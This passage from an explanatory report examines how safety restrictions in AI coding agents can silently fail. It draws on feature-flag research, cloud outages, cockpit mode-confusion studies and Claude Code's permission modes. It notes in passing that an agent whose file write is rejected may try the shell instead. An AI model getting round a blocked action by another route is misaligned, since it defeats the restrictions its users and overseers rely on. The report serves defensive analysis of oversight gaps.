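The 1% is only an illustration, but 30 call sites is a plausible number for a large agent. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code. Not all of them can write files, but if 43 call sites needed a check, the chance that at least one lacked it would be about 35%. If the check were inside disk.write, the file tools would need it in only one place, although shell commands would still need their own.

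The omissions are unlikely to be independent, because programmers copy code from one tool to the next, and a programmer who misunderstands a mode will probably misunderstand it everywhere. With 30 sites and a 1% chance of an omission at each, the average number of gaps is 0.3 however the omissions are related. But the chance of at least one gap ranges from 1%, if the omissions always occur together and leave all 30 sites open, to 30%, if no two ever occur together. Shared misunderstandings make a gap less likely than the 26% expected under independence, but when one occurs it affects many more sites.

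Some call sites are also probably more likely than others to lack the check. The main file tool gets the most attention, and a rarely used tool added in a hurry gets the least. If the file tool rejects a write, the agent may try the shell next, so one missing check can matter more than its share of the call sites suggests.

### Why do tests and users miss it?

Most tests confirm that a feature works. They pass even when a restriction is missing, because files still save and commands still run. A test reveals the gap only if it attempts a forbidden action, expects a refusal, and uses the route and flag values that skip the check. In the plan-mode example, a test of both tools under the first row's settings would pass and leave the other three rows untested.

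Tests can also fail without reporting it. According to Anthropic, until October 2026 Claude Code's tool for testing plugins could report success even though an expectation inside a hook had failed. A correct test for a safety hook could therefore have passed when it should have failed.

Users are also poor at detecting a missing check, because they complain when a check interrupts their work, but its absence makes the work go more smoothly. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. About 67% were functional bugs, meaning a core capability did not work, and only 1.7% (66 bugs) concerned security. The most common symptoms were API errors, terminal problems and failed commands, which users notice immediately.

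The low figure for security doesn't show that such faults are rare, because people may report them privately and can only report what they notice. Zhang and colleagues also excluded reports of problems caused by users' misuse or configuration errors. A complaint that a restriction had not applied would not have counted as a bug if the cause was a setting in the wrong file.

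## Why do feature flags pile up, and do they do more good than harm?

With only two flags, the imaginary coding agent had a gap in three of its four combinations of settings. Real programs have far more flags. Microsoft Office had about 12,000 active flags at the time of *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022). The delivery company DoorDash manages more than 56,000, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026). Developers intend most flags to be temporary. Researchers have measured how long flags stay in the code and asked developers why they stay, but they know much less about how often leftover flags cause harm.

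### How long do flags stay?

Rahman, Querel and colleagues (2016) followed the flags in Google's Chrome browser through 39 releases between 2010 and 2015. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* reports their finding that 53% of the release flags stayed in the code for more than ten releases, which at Chrome's pace was over a year. Hodgson recommends keeping such flags for only a week or two. *On the Removal of Feature Toggles*, by Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021), adds that the number of flags in Chrome rose steadily except for a temporary drop when Google ran a removal campaign. Rahman and colleagues classed the leftover flags as technical debt, meaning postponed work that makes later changes harder. The flags' age does not show whether any of them caused a fault.

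Hoyos and colleagues found that developers in 12 open-source Python projects removed flags faster, deleting 75% of the flag code within 49 weeks of adding it. In a survey of 61 practitioners, most said they removed flags when a feature became stable, during regular audits or while reworking code. About 5% kept kill switches for long periods or did not remove flags at all.

The longest record comes from *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026), whose researchers went through the version histories of two large open-source programs. Kubernetes manages software across many machines, and GitLab is a platform for software development. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026) counts every flag that developers added or removed up to August 2025:

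| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Years of flag history | 8.5 | 5 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Still active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifetime | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any removed flag | 8 | 25 |

The median lifetimes include flags that were still active at the end. Leaving those out would make flags look shorter-lived than they are, because flags that nobody removes would never be counted.

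The Kubernetes totals may overstate both additions and removals. Developers reformatted or re-sorted the list of flags three times, and the counting method recorded each moved line as one removal and one addition. These changes account for roughly 210 apparent additions. If the totals include all of them, developers removed about 60% of the flags they actually added, not the 74% calculated from the raw totals.

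Most of GitLab's build-up of flags happened before the end of 2020, so the study's "critical" rating, based on an average of 6.5 extra flags a month, overstates the later growth. GitLab had 335 active flags by the end of that year, largely because its developers had merged 222 of them in one migration. Over the next four and a half years the total rose by only 68, or a little over one a month, which is "sustainable" on the study's scale. Developers were adding dozens of flags a month during that time and removing almost as many, so flags don't have to pile up even when they are used heavily.

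When additions and removals roughly balance, the number of flags in a program equals the number added per month times the average number of months each one stays. GitLab added about 55 flags a month and had 394 on an average day, which implies that a flag stayed for about seven months. Halving that time would halve the total, even if developers kept adding flags at the same rate. The median flag lasted about six release cycles in both GitLab, which releases monthly, and Kubernetes, which releases quarterly. Developers may therefore be timing removals by releases rather than by the calendar, but two projects are too few to establish a rule.

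### Why do developers leave flags in place?

A developer can add a flag in a few lines, and it makes their own release safer the same day. Removing it later takes more work and could break a working feature. Removal simplifies the code, but this mostly helps whoever edits that part of the program next.

For *Exploring Differences and Commonalities between Feature Flags and Configuration Options* (2020), Meinicke, Wong and colleagues interviewed nine people who used flags or built the systems that manage them. One described wrapping a small fix in a flag, moving on to other work, and finding it hard to go back three months later to remove a flag around five lines of code. Two others said removal could take a week because the condition in the code, the stored values and the flag's declaration each had to be reviewed and tested separately. Sometimes the job fell to a new developer because the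 flag's author had left the team.

Another interviewee's company had identified tens of thousands of flags that it no longer seemed to need. It removed about 1% of them and could not show how much difference that made. The company had little incentive to remove more because it knew how much work removal took but could not measure the harm of keeping the flags. InfoQ (2020) reported that Uber's engineers gave similar reasons for their backlog of old flags: they often could not tell whether a flag was still in use, its owner had moved on, and developers had no incentive to clean up.

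Meinicke and colleagues also separate flags from configuration options. An option is a lasting choice for the user, such as whether to keep logs, while a flag is usually a temporary decision for the developer. The distinction matters because deleting an option can break a setup that some user depends on. But flags can turn into options. For example, a release flag may end up marking a feature that only premium customers get. Once users control a setting, the developers may no longer know which values are in use. The interviewees generally did not track what each flag was for.

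*Software Development with Feature Toggles* suggests that companies put more effort into creating flags than into removing them. Its survey received 20 responses from at least 17 companies. All 20 respondents used a system for managing flags, and 17 set default values, but only 7 documented details such as a flag's owner. Nine created a task for removing each flag, and 4 used automatic reminders. One practitioner had seen removal tasks stay at the top of a team's list for six months, always due the following week. Only one respondent used "time bombs", which make a test fail or stop the program from starting once a flag passes its expiry date. These figures may overstate use, because for most of the practices the researchers counted a company as a user if it followed the practice about half of the time.

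Stricter rules seem to help. Meinicke and colleagues heard of one organization where software containing stale flags would not build, and of others that capped the number of flags per team. Their interviewees generally reported fewer problems where the removal process was stricter. Nine interviews are too few to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the companies, but the pattern fits what happened in Chrome, where the number of flags fell temporarily when Google organized a campaign to remove them.

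A team can also avoid creating the flag. *Feature Flag* advises developers to release in small steps, or to build the rest of a new feature before adding the button that leads to it. Fowler recommends release flags only when neither approach works.

### Can software remove old flags?

Uber built a tool called Piranha to make flags easier to remove. It wanted to reduce technical debt, which made the code harder to work on and bloated the company's apps (*Introducing Piranha*, 2020). An engineer gives Piranha the flag's name and the behavior to keep. Piranha parses the source code into a tree, finds the conditions that test the flag, deletes the branch that can no longer run and sends the proposed change to the flag's author. Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha generated changes for 1,381 flags, or 17% of Uber's total. Developers accepted 65% of the changes without editing them, and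 more than 85% compiled and passed their tests. These figures measure how well the tool removed code, not how many failures the removals prevented.

Piranha depends on recognizing patterns in the code, which did not work at DoorDash because a flag's name is in one file, the function that looks it up is in another, and the code that acts on its value is in a third. Chandratre and Datar, who work at DoorDash, used language models instead. One model finds every mention of a flag and looks up its current value in the company's live system. An engineer confirms that value. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then edits the code and the tests, and opens a change for review only after the tests pass.

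Chandratre and Datar evaluated the system on the 50 flags it had processed most recently. Reviewers accepted 31 changes as they stood and 14 after minor revisions, and engineers had to step in on the other 5. On average, each flag cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes, against the company's estimate of one to two hours by hand. All 6 simple removals succeeded on the first attempt, but only 11 of the 26 complex ones did, and another 11 were usable after revision. In the 5 failures, the model had removed most of the old code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50 changes, but they were judging their own tool at one company and ran it only once on each flag.

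DoorDash counts a flag as stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and it is neither archived nor on a list of exceptions. In May 2026, 1,659 flags met that definition. Removing them all would cost about $8,000 in model fees, at $4.79 per flag, which is trivial for a company of that size. The harder parts are choosing the right value to keep and reviewing the change.

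A flag's default in the code may differ from its value in the live system, so a removal tool that reads only the code could make the wrong value permanent. For instance, the imaginary agent's new_checker flag could be on for every user while its default in the code was still off. A tool that used the default would delete the check. If it also deleted the check's tests, the remaining tests would probably pass. DoorDash looks up the live value and requires human confirmation to prevent this kind of mistake.

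Chandratre and Datar list similar systems at Google, Duolingo, Atlassian and other companies, none of which had published success rates. There is even less evidence on whether AI-written code increases the number of flags. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* predicts an increase because faster development means more experiments, but does not measure whether this happens. Language models make flags easier to remove as well as to add, so the number could rise or fall.

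### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

Even a flag with an owner and a clear purpose can depend on another flag without anyone knowing. One flag often determines whether the program looks at another at all:

```
if (flagIsOn("A")) {
  if (flagIsOn("B")) checkAction();
}
```

If B controls a safety check, turning off A disables the check while B's stored value remains "on".

Schröder and colleagues looked for such dependencies in Microsoft Office by analyzing its logs, which record each flag lookup and the value it returned. In the example above, a lookup of B should follow a lookup of A only if A returned "on". Real logs are noisier. For one pair of Office flags, the second was looked up after about 90% of the 5,152 lookups that returned "off" for the first, but after only 10 of the 10,089 that returned "on", so the second probably depends on the first being off.

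To score a pair, the researchers calculated how often B followed each value of A, and how often each value of A preceded B. In a perfect dependency, all four proportions would be exactly 0 or 1. The error score is the average distance from those ideal values. For this pair, the score for "B depends on A being off" is

(0.00 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.05,

while the score for the opposite dependency is 0.95.

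In a week of logs, with about 2.5 million lookups a day, the method found 593 pairs of flags with an error of 0.25 or less, involving 612 flags. The researchers checked a sample against the source code and found that about 90% of the pairs at that error level were real dependencies. One cluster connected 102 flags. The researchers could not estimate how many dependencies the method had missed, and they did not study how long flags lasted or how many flags developers removed.

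These results complicate the view of most people Meinicke and colleagues interviewed, who believed that their flags rarely affected one another. The 612 flags are only about 5% of those in Office, so "rarely" may be right for a flag chosen at random. But Schröder and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, had seen many cases in which untested interactions caused unwanted behavior. They gave no count and left the link between dependencies and faults for later work.

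Nobody can test every combination of flags in a program of this size. If all 12,000 flags were simple on/off switches, there would be 2^12,000 combinations. The paper gives the number as about 72 million, but that is the number of pairs of flags. Testers can cover every pair of settings with far fewer than 2^12,000 runs.

### Two outages, with and without a flag

Google blamed an outage partly on the lack of a feature flag. On 29 May 2025 it added new code to Service Control, the system that checks quotas and policies for Google Cloud. According to Google's incident report, which the software company Ventrata copied to its own status page, Google installed the code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change and none occurred during the installation.

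Policy data with unintentionally blank fields arrived on 12 June. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the data spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region because the new code tried to use a missing value. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

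Google reported that a flag would have let engineers turn on the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's conclusion that it would then have caught the fault in staging, the environment where it tries out changes. This is plausible, but the trial would have had to include a policy with blank fields to trigger the faulty code. The regional installation was also gradual, and it missed the fault because nothing triggered that code. A flag would still have given Google more chances to find the fault before it affected everyone.

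The new code did have a kill switch, which Google calls a "red-button". According to Cyber Security News, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the switch within 40. Without it, they would presumably have had to write and install a corrected version while the system was down.

Six months later, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which runs a network that handles traffic for many websites and filters out malicious requests. On 5 December 2025, its engineers turned off an internal tool for testing the filter's rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the system they used sends each change to all its servers within seconds, with no gradual rollout. The change exposed a bug in an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests to websites, and visitors received error messages. Cloudflare says the outage affected 28% of the applications behind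 its network for about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare's engineers had followed the standard procedure for a kill switch that had worked several times before, but they had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", according to the Cloudflare report quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025). When they turned that rule off, later code looked for a value that did not exist and failed.

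The two outages happened in similar ways, although one seems to support using flags and the other seems to count against it. In each case, a change spread worldwide within seconds and reached code that had never run in that situation and could not handle a missing value. Google could have introduced its new checks gradually, but operators need a kill switch to work quickly, so they can't rely on a gradual rollout to find its bugs during an emergency. They have to test it beforehand on each kind of rule or feature it can turn off.

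Interviewees told Meinicke and colleagues that they sometimes switched to untested combinations of flags in emergencies, for instance to turn off a feature that was crashing the whole system. Some had discussed limiting emergency changes to combinations they had already tested, but none had built a way to do it.

Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, nevertheless defends kill switches because systems will eventually do something unexpected, and operators can respond better if they have more ways to change a running system. Google's recovery and Cloudflare's earlier successes with the same switch support this. Cloudflare's outage is a good reason to test kill switches rather than remove them.

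Neither case applies fully to safety restrictions, because both failures were obvious. Engineers watch for crashes and error messages during a gradual release, and stop it when the numbers rise. A disabled safety check may cause no errors or complaints, so a company could expand the release from 1% of users to all of them without noticing the problem, unless somebody attempted forbidden actions along the way.

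### Does the number of flags matter?

None of these studies compares failures between teams with many flags and teams with few. The argument against having many flags is mainly mathematical, since each additional on/off flag doubles the number of possible combinations. A consultant interviewed by Meinicke and colleagues called more than 20 flags per team "worrisome", but that was a rule of thumb. GitLab has about five times as many flags per line of code as Kubernetes, and the researchers who counted them considered both approaches valid.

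Age is a better warning sign, though an imperfect one. Over time the surrounding program changes and the people who understood the flag leave, as happened with the code that Knight had not used for nine years. But Google's faulty code was only two weeks old. Some old flags are also worth keeping. A kill switch that nobody has needed for a year would meet DoorDash's definition of stale unless somebody had listed it as an exception, but deleting it would remove a protection.

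The evidence on ownership comes mostly from interviews and surveys, but it is consistent. Uber's engineers and Meinicke's interviewees both described flags whose authors had moved on, leaving nobody who could safely decide what to do with them. Ownership records also need upkeep. Google had a spreadsheet of Chrome's flags and their owners, but people changed it only three times in each of 2018 and 2019. The researchers who noticed this thought the developers might have moved to another tool.

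Testing has the most direct support, because Knight, Google and Cloudflare all ran code under conditions where nobody had recently tested it. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often untested code fails, but they do suggest where to look first. A vendor with 400 flags may have only a dozen that can turn off a safety restriction, and it would learn more from testing those dozen both on and off than from deleting 100 of the others.

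## Why do trained operators lose track of an automated system's mode?

A vendor can learn what a program does with each setting by testing a safety flag both on and off, but the person using the program has to know which setting applies right now and what follows from it. Researchers and accident investigators have repeatedly found airline pilots who were wrong about what their automation was doing, even though pilots have years of training, their lives depend on getting this right, and the cockpit displays the current mode.

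Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied the problem for NASA. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) treats a mode error as a breakdown between a person and a machine. It occurs only when the operator has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes.

### Why modes multiply

An airliner's autopilot steers the aircraft, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. These systems have different modes. In some, pilots give them a small task, such as holding a heading. In others, a flight management computer directs the systems to fly a whole route the pilots have typed in. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots had at least five automated ways to change altitude.

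Designers add modes because each one is useful in some situation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) points out that cockpits become complex without anyone deciding to make them so. Features accumulate as manufacturers try to please many airlines, and every mode remains available even to pilots whose airline never uses it. Each airline teaches its own "basic" set of modes, and pilots learn the rest on the job. Feature flags accumulate in much the same way.

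Early automation had one mode setting for each function, so an indicator could show it in one fixed place. In newer cockpits, several subsystems each have their own modes, and the labels are spread across several displays. Pilots have to combine these labels to work out what the aircraft will do.

### How automation changes mode by itself

A simple device changes mode only when somebody changes it. An aircraft's automation can also change mode on its own, either when it reaches a target, such as a selected altitude, or to protect the aircraft. If a 737-300 pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, the system switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe, and the rate of climb can change abruptly.

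Pilots found it hard to follow mode changes that they had not commanded. When Sarter and Woods surveyed 737-300 pilots at one airline, they received 28 reports of surprise at such changes. About two-thirds of the 135 respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. The survey went to 887 pilots, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply.

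A pilot's own action can also change the mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. This mode does not enforce the altitude limits pilots have programmed. Pilots could select it directly with the altitude knob, or enter it indirectly by pulling the speed knob in a certain other mode or by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously selected.

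The pilot apparently entered open descent in this last way. Sarter and Woods infer that he did not realize how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

On a word processor, a user has to do something in the wrong mode to cause an error. When automation can change its own mode and then carry out a long sequence of actions, an operator can also make an error by failing to step in.

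### Why an indicator is not enough

Airliners show the active modes as short labels on the main flight display. Woods and Sarter distinguish available data, which is somewhere in the cockpit, from observable data, which a busy pilot can easily interpret. They consider the mode labels a clear case of data that is available but hardly observable. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

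Crews in the research usually realized they had misunderstood the mode when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than by reading the mode labels. By then there may be little time to recover. The labels show the current mode but not what will happen next, and modes change fastest during busy periods such as the final approach. Some displays are also easy to misread. On one aircraft, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, depending on its mode, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

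Some people in the industry put more emphasis on the pilots. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal quoted Eddie Racca, a human-factors manager at Airbus, as saying that pilots "don't realise the core importance" of the mode display. Woods and Sarter, however, argue that telling pilots to watch the labels more closely generally doesn't work, because other tasks compete for their attention. They recommend displays that highlight changes and show what the automation will do next.

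The right remedy depends on the operator's mistake. A clearer label helps a pilot who is mistaken about which mode the aircraft is in, but not one who reads the label correctly and misunderstands what the aircraft does in that mode. It also does little for a pilot who understands the current mode but doesn't foresee that it is about to change.

### The Boeing 737 experiment

Sarter and Woods tested all of this with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on that aircraft. Each pilot flew a 60-minute simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and said. The researchers had planned events for the pilot to handle during the flight and questions to ask in quiet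 moments.

Routine work went well. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with standard tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The results were much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations or about what the automation would do:

| Probe | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the autothrottle; 16 did not mention it |
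| Predict the mode labels during takeoff | 5 expected both main labels, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| Say when go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, 7 did not know |
| Name the three ways out of approach mode | 3 named all three, 3 named two, 7 mixed right and wrong answers, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the system holds speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 9 knew for one kind, 8 for the other |

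The aborted takeoff was potentially the most dangerous. As a 737-300 starts its takeoff run, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back before the plane reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. At 64 knots, the autothrottle enters a hold mode, which leaves the throttles wherever the pilot puts them.

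The question told pilots that the autothrottle was on, so the 16 who left it connected knew that. When the researchers asked them directly whether they would disconnect it, three realized their omission. Two were unsure and suggested holding the throttles back by hand. Of the four who had disconnected it, one believed this was standard procedure but did not know the reason for it. Sarter and Woods use the term "inert" for knowledge that a person has but fails to use when it is needed.

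The approach-mode probe imitated a request from air traffic control to turn away to avoid a collision. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would get them out of the mode. Hollister (1998) reports that in separate simulator programmes, some crews also had trouble breaking off an approach with the autopilot connected, and some newer aircraft took longer to turn away than older ones.

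Later in the approach, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of this on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. The researchers did not time how long the pilots took. The percentages reported for the follow-up questions fit 13 pilots rather than 20, so some pilots may not have answered.

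Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target but forgot to turn on the mode that would fly to it, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, once each. But experienced pilots did markedly better on only three of the other tasks. One pilot said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such gaps can go unnoticed for years because ordinary flights rarely include an aborted takeoff.

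The experiment shows that experienced pilots can handle the system competently every day and still misunderstand parts of it, but its results are not error rates for ordinary flying. The researchers chose probes in areas where they already knew that pilots had trouble, and the participants were a small group of volunteers. Each flew without their usual partner, who might have caught a mistake. Many answers were spoken, and a pilot who cannot recite a label may still recognize it when it appears. However, a pilot may have more time to think when calmly asked about an aborted takeoff than during a real one.

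### Newer aircraft and larger samples

The same two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, which was among the most automated airliners of the time. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities than on the older 737-300 to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought this might be because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

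In a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe examined whether pilots understand surprises that have already happened. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and analyzed 178 of the replies. Each pilot explained three of five events. In one, which resembles the Bangalore case, the pilot selects a lower altitude when the aircraft is about to level off, and the aircraft keeps climbing.

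The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations ranged from 83% for an aircraft that overshot its turn toward the runway to 21% for one that missed altitude limits on a programmed descent. It was 49% for the levelling-off event. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but these appear to be numbers of pilots, not percentages.) Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation becomes more complex, though they don't describe an independent measure of complexity, and five events are a small sample for finding a trend.

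Flight experience, time in automated aircraft and source of training did not predict how well pilots did. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but did not explain the events any better. The pilots answered on paper, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Still, the result agrees with the 737 experiment's finding that flying hours alone do not fill the gaps in pilots' understanding.

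The aviation industry has tried to reduce mode confusion through policy as well as design. In late 2005 CAST, a US aviation safety group, commissioned a model automation policy for airlines to help reduce it. Mode confusion still occurs, and Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still calls automation surprises a significant safety concern. *Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around*, by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes crews near the ground who were trying to climb without having engaged go-around mode. FlightGlobal's *Go-around inquiries show undetected mode changes remain a crucial issue* reports that the BEA considers a later incident with a Boeing 737-800 at Paris Orly evidence that its analysis still applies.

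### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

In 2013, a Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected "flight level change", a mode in which the aircraft heads for the altitude selected on the control panel. According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the accident, that altitude was 3,000 feet, for use if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

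The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers changed the autothrottle's mode to HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. He then pushed the nose down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the new mode.

HOLD lets a pilot adjust the power briefly without first disconnecting the autothrottle, as older aircraft required. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's operations group on this accident, explains that with HOLD the autothrottle yields control when it senses that the pilot has moved the levers. This is convenient only if the pilot knows that the autothrottle has yielded control.

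All three kinds of misunderstanding played a part. The crew did not know that the autothrottle was in HOLD. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying also misunderstood how overriding the autothrottle during this kind of descent affects airspeed, and how the feature that can re-engage the autothrottle works. He also did not foresee that flight level change would make the aircraft climb. A brighter HOLD label would have addressed only the crew's failure to notice the mode.

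At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its correct approach speed of 137 knots, but it was still slowing with the engines at idle and descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. At about 200 feet, they realized they were too low and slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

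Two other parts of the system might have helped. The autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The crew was following Asiana's informal practice of turning both off and then turning one back on, but the two were never off together. The aircraft also had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, and the NTSB found that such an alert may not be effective during an approach.

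How much of the accident was a mode problem is debatable. The instruments showed the airspeed throughout, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was getting too low. The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed, their delay in abandoning the landing and the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control. It listed fatigue, training and the complexity of the automation as contributing factors. Its slides, *Operational Factors*, also criticize the lack of manual flying at Asiana, whose policy was to use automation as much as possible.

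According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that the crew reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that the design should have made it do so. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding of poor monitoring, since pilots who think a machine is controlling the speed have less reason to watch the speed. The NTSB listed expectation and reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring, and recommended changes to both design and training.

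### Does "mode awareness" explain anything?

Loss of mode awareness is a circular explanation for why the Asiana crew missed the change to HOLD if the only evidence of that loss is that they missed the change.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make this kind of objection to several popular concepts in the study of human error, mainly complacency, or excessive trust in automation. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into parts that researchers can measure. They add that the concepts cannot be proved wrong and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for. They would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

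Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three such concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments on each and argued that researchers can define them in measurable terms. This answers the charge that the concepts lack evidence, but an investigator can still misuse them by applying a label after an accident without having measured anything.

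Sarter and Woods had already conceded part of the objection in 1993, when they called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes, such as directing attention and keeping track of what affects a changing system, and urged researchers to study those processes. Woods also criticized concepts of this kind in a 2002 paper with Dekker.

Mode awareness is easier to defend as a concept than complacency because questions about a mode usually have a right answer. In the 737 experiment, the researchers asked pilots when go-around mode would become available and checked their answers against how the aircraft works. Fifteen of the 20 pilots could not give the altitude, and the researchers could show this without an accident. The reasoning becomes circular again when someone infers a pilot's state of mind only from a bad outcome, as in parts of the Bangalore account.

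The dispute also concerns blame. Dekker has since objected that investigators and courts accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as though that were a cause. *Broken components versus broken systems* responds that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, not to one person. For Asiana, this means asking why the displayed information that the autothrottle was in HOLD never reached anyone who could act on it. The NTSB's findings partly explain this. The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and the pilot monitoring was probably attending to the flaps.

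### What carries over to software agents?

None of these studies involved software agents. The findings most likely to carry over are those about how automated systems work, not those specific to flying. Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives them weak feedback. A coding agent may take dozens of steps after one request. Its mode can change as a side effect of another choice, such as turning off telemetry in Claude Code, and a label like "plan mode on" does not show the mode's exceptions.

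Daily success probably misleads users of agents as much as it misled pilots. Someone who has used plan mode a hundred times may never have seen the agent attempt an edit, and so may not know whether the program would block it. Users may have larger gaps in their knowledge than pilots, because nobody requires them to train or pass a test.

Other differences make the problem easier. A pilot on final approach has seconds to act, while a programmer can often stop the agent and read the documentation. Software can also pause and ask for approval before a risky step, though this helps only if the user reads the request carefully.

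Pilots usually discovered their mistakes about the mode because the aircraft did something unexpected, but an agent that has silently lost a restriction may give no such clue. The cockpit studies are mostly about pilots who missed or misunderstood an accurate display. If an agent's status bar is wrong, it will mislead even a user who reads it carefully, so better mode awareness can't replace a correct display and a working check.

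Researchers still need to test how often users of agents are wrong about the mode, and whether they do worse when supervising several agents at once. They could easily adapt the 737 method by interrupting people during realistic programming work and asking which mode the agent is in, whether it could run a particular command without approval, and what would change the mode. They could then compare the answers with what the program does. They should include people who have used the agent for months, since experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge. Engineers can also look for confusing modes before users encounter them by modelling the system, as Andre and Degani did with the cruise control.

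## What do a coding agent's permission modes enforce?

To adapt the pilot study to coding agents, researchers would need an answer key covering what each mode allows, what puts a session into that mode, and when the on-screen label is wrong. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code could supply most of that key. The answers need dates because the program changes quickly. *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates that version to 25 August 2026 and counts 61 changes in it. By 23 November, Anthropic was documenting a setting that requires version 2.1.319.

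### The six modes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic described the modes as follows:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| acceptEdits | Reading, editing, and common file commands such as moving and deleting, inside the working directory | Work the user will review afterward |
| plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves if auto mode is available | Exploring code before changing it |
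| auto | Everything, subject to background checks | Long tasks |
| dontAsk | Reading and whatever the user has approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest | Automated scripts |
| bypassPermissions | Everything, with a few exceptions | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Some mode names are misleading. In a settings file, the value for Manual mode is `default`, which was accurate when sessions normally started in that mode. Since version 2.1.228 (2.1.233 on Windows), sessions on several plans have started in auto mode instead, so setting the starting mode to `default` on those plans selects Manual mode rather than the actual default.

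In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about, though a user might take the name to mean "go ahead without asking". The status bar marks dontAsk with the same double arrow as acceptEdits, auto and bypassPermissions, while Manual and plan get a pause symbol.

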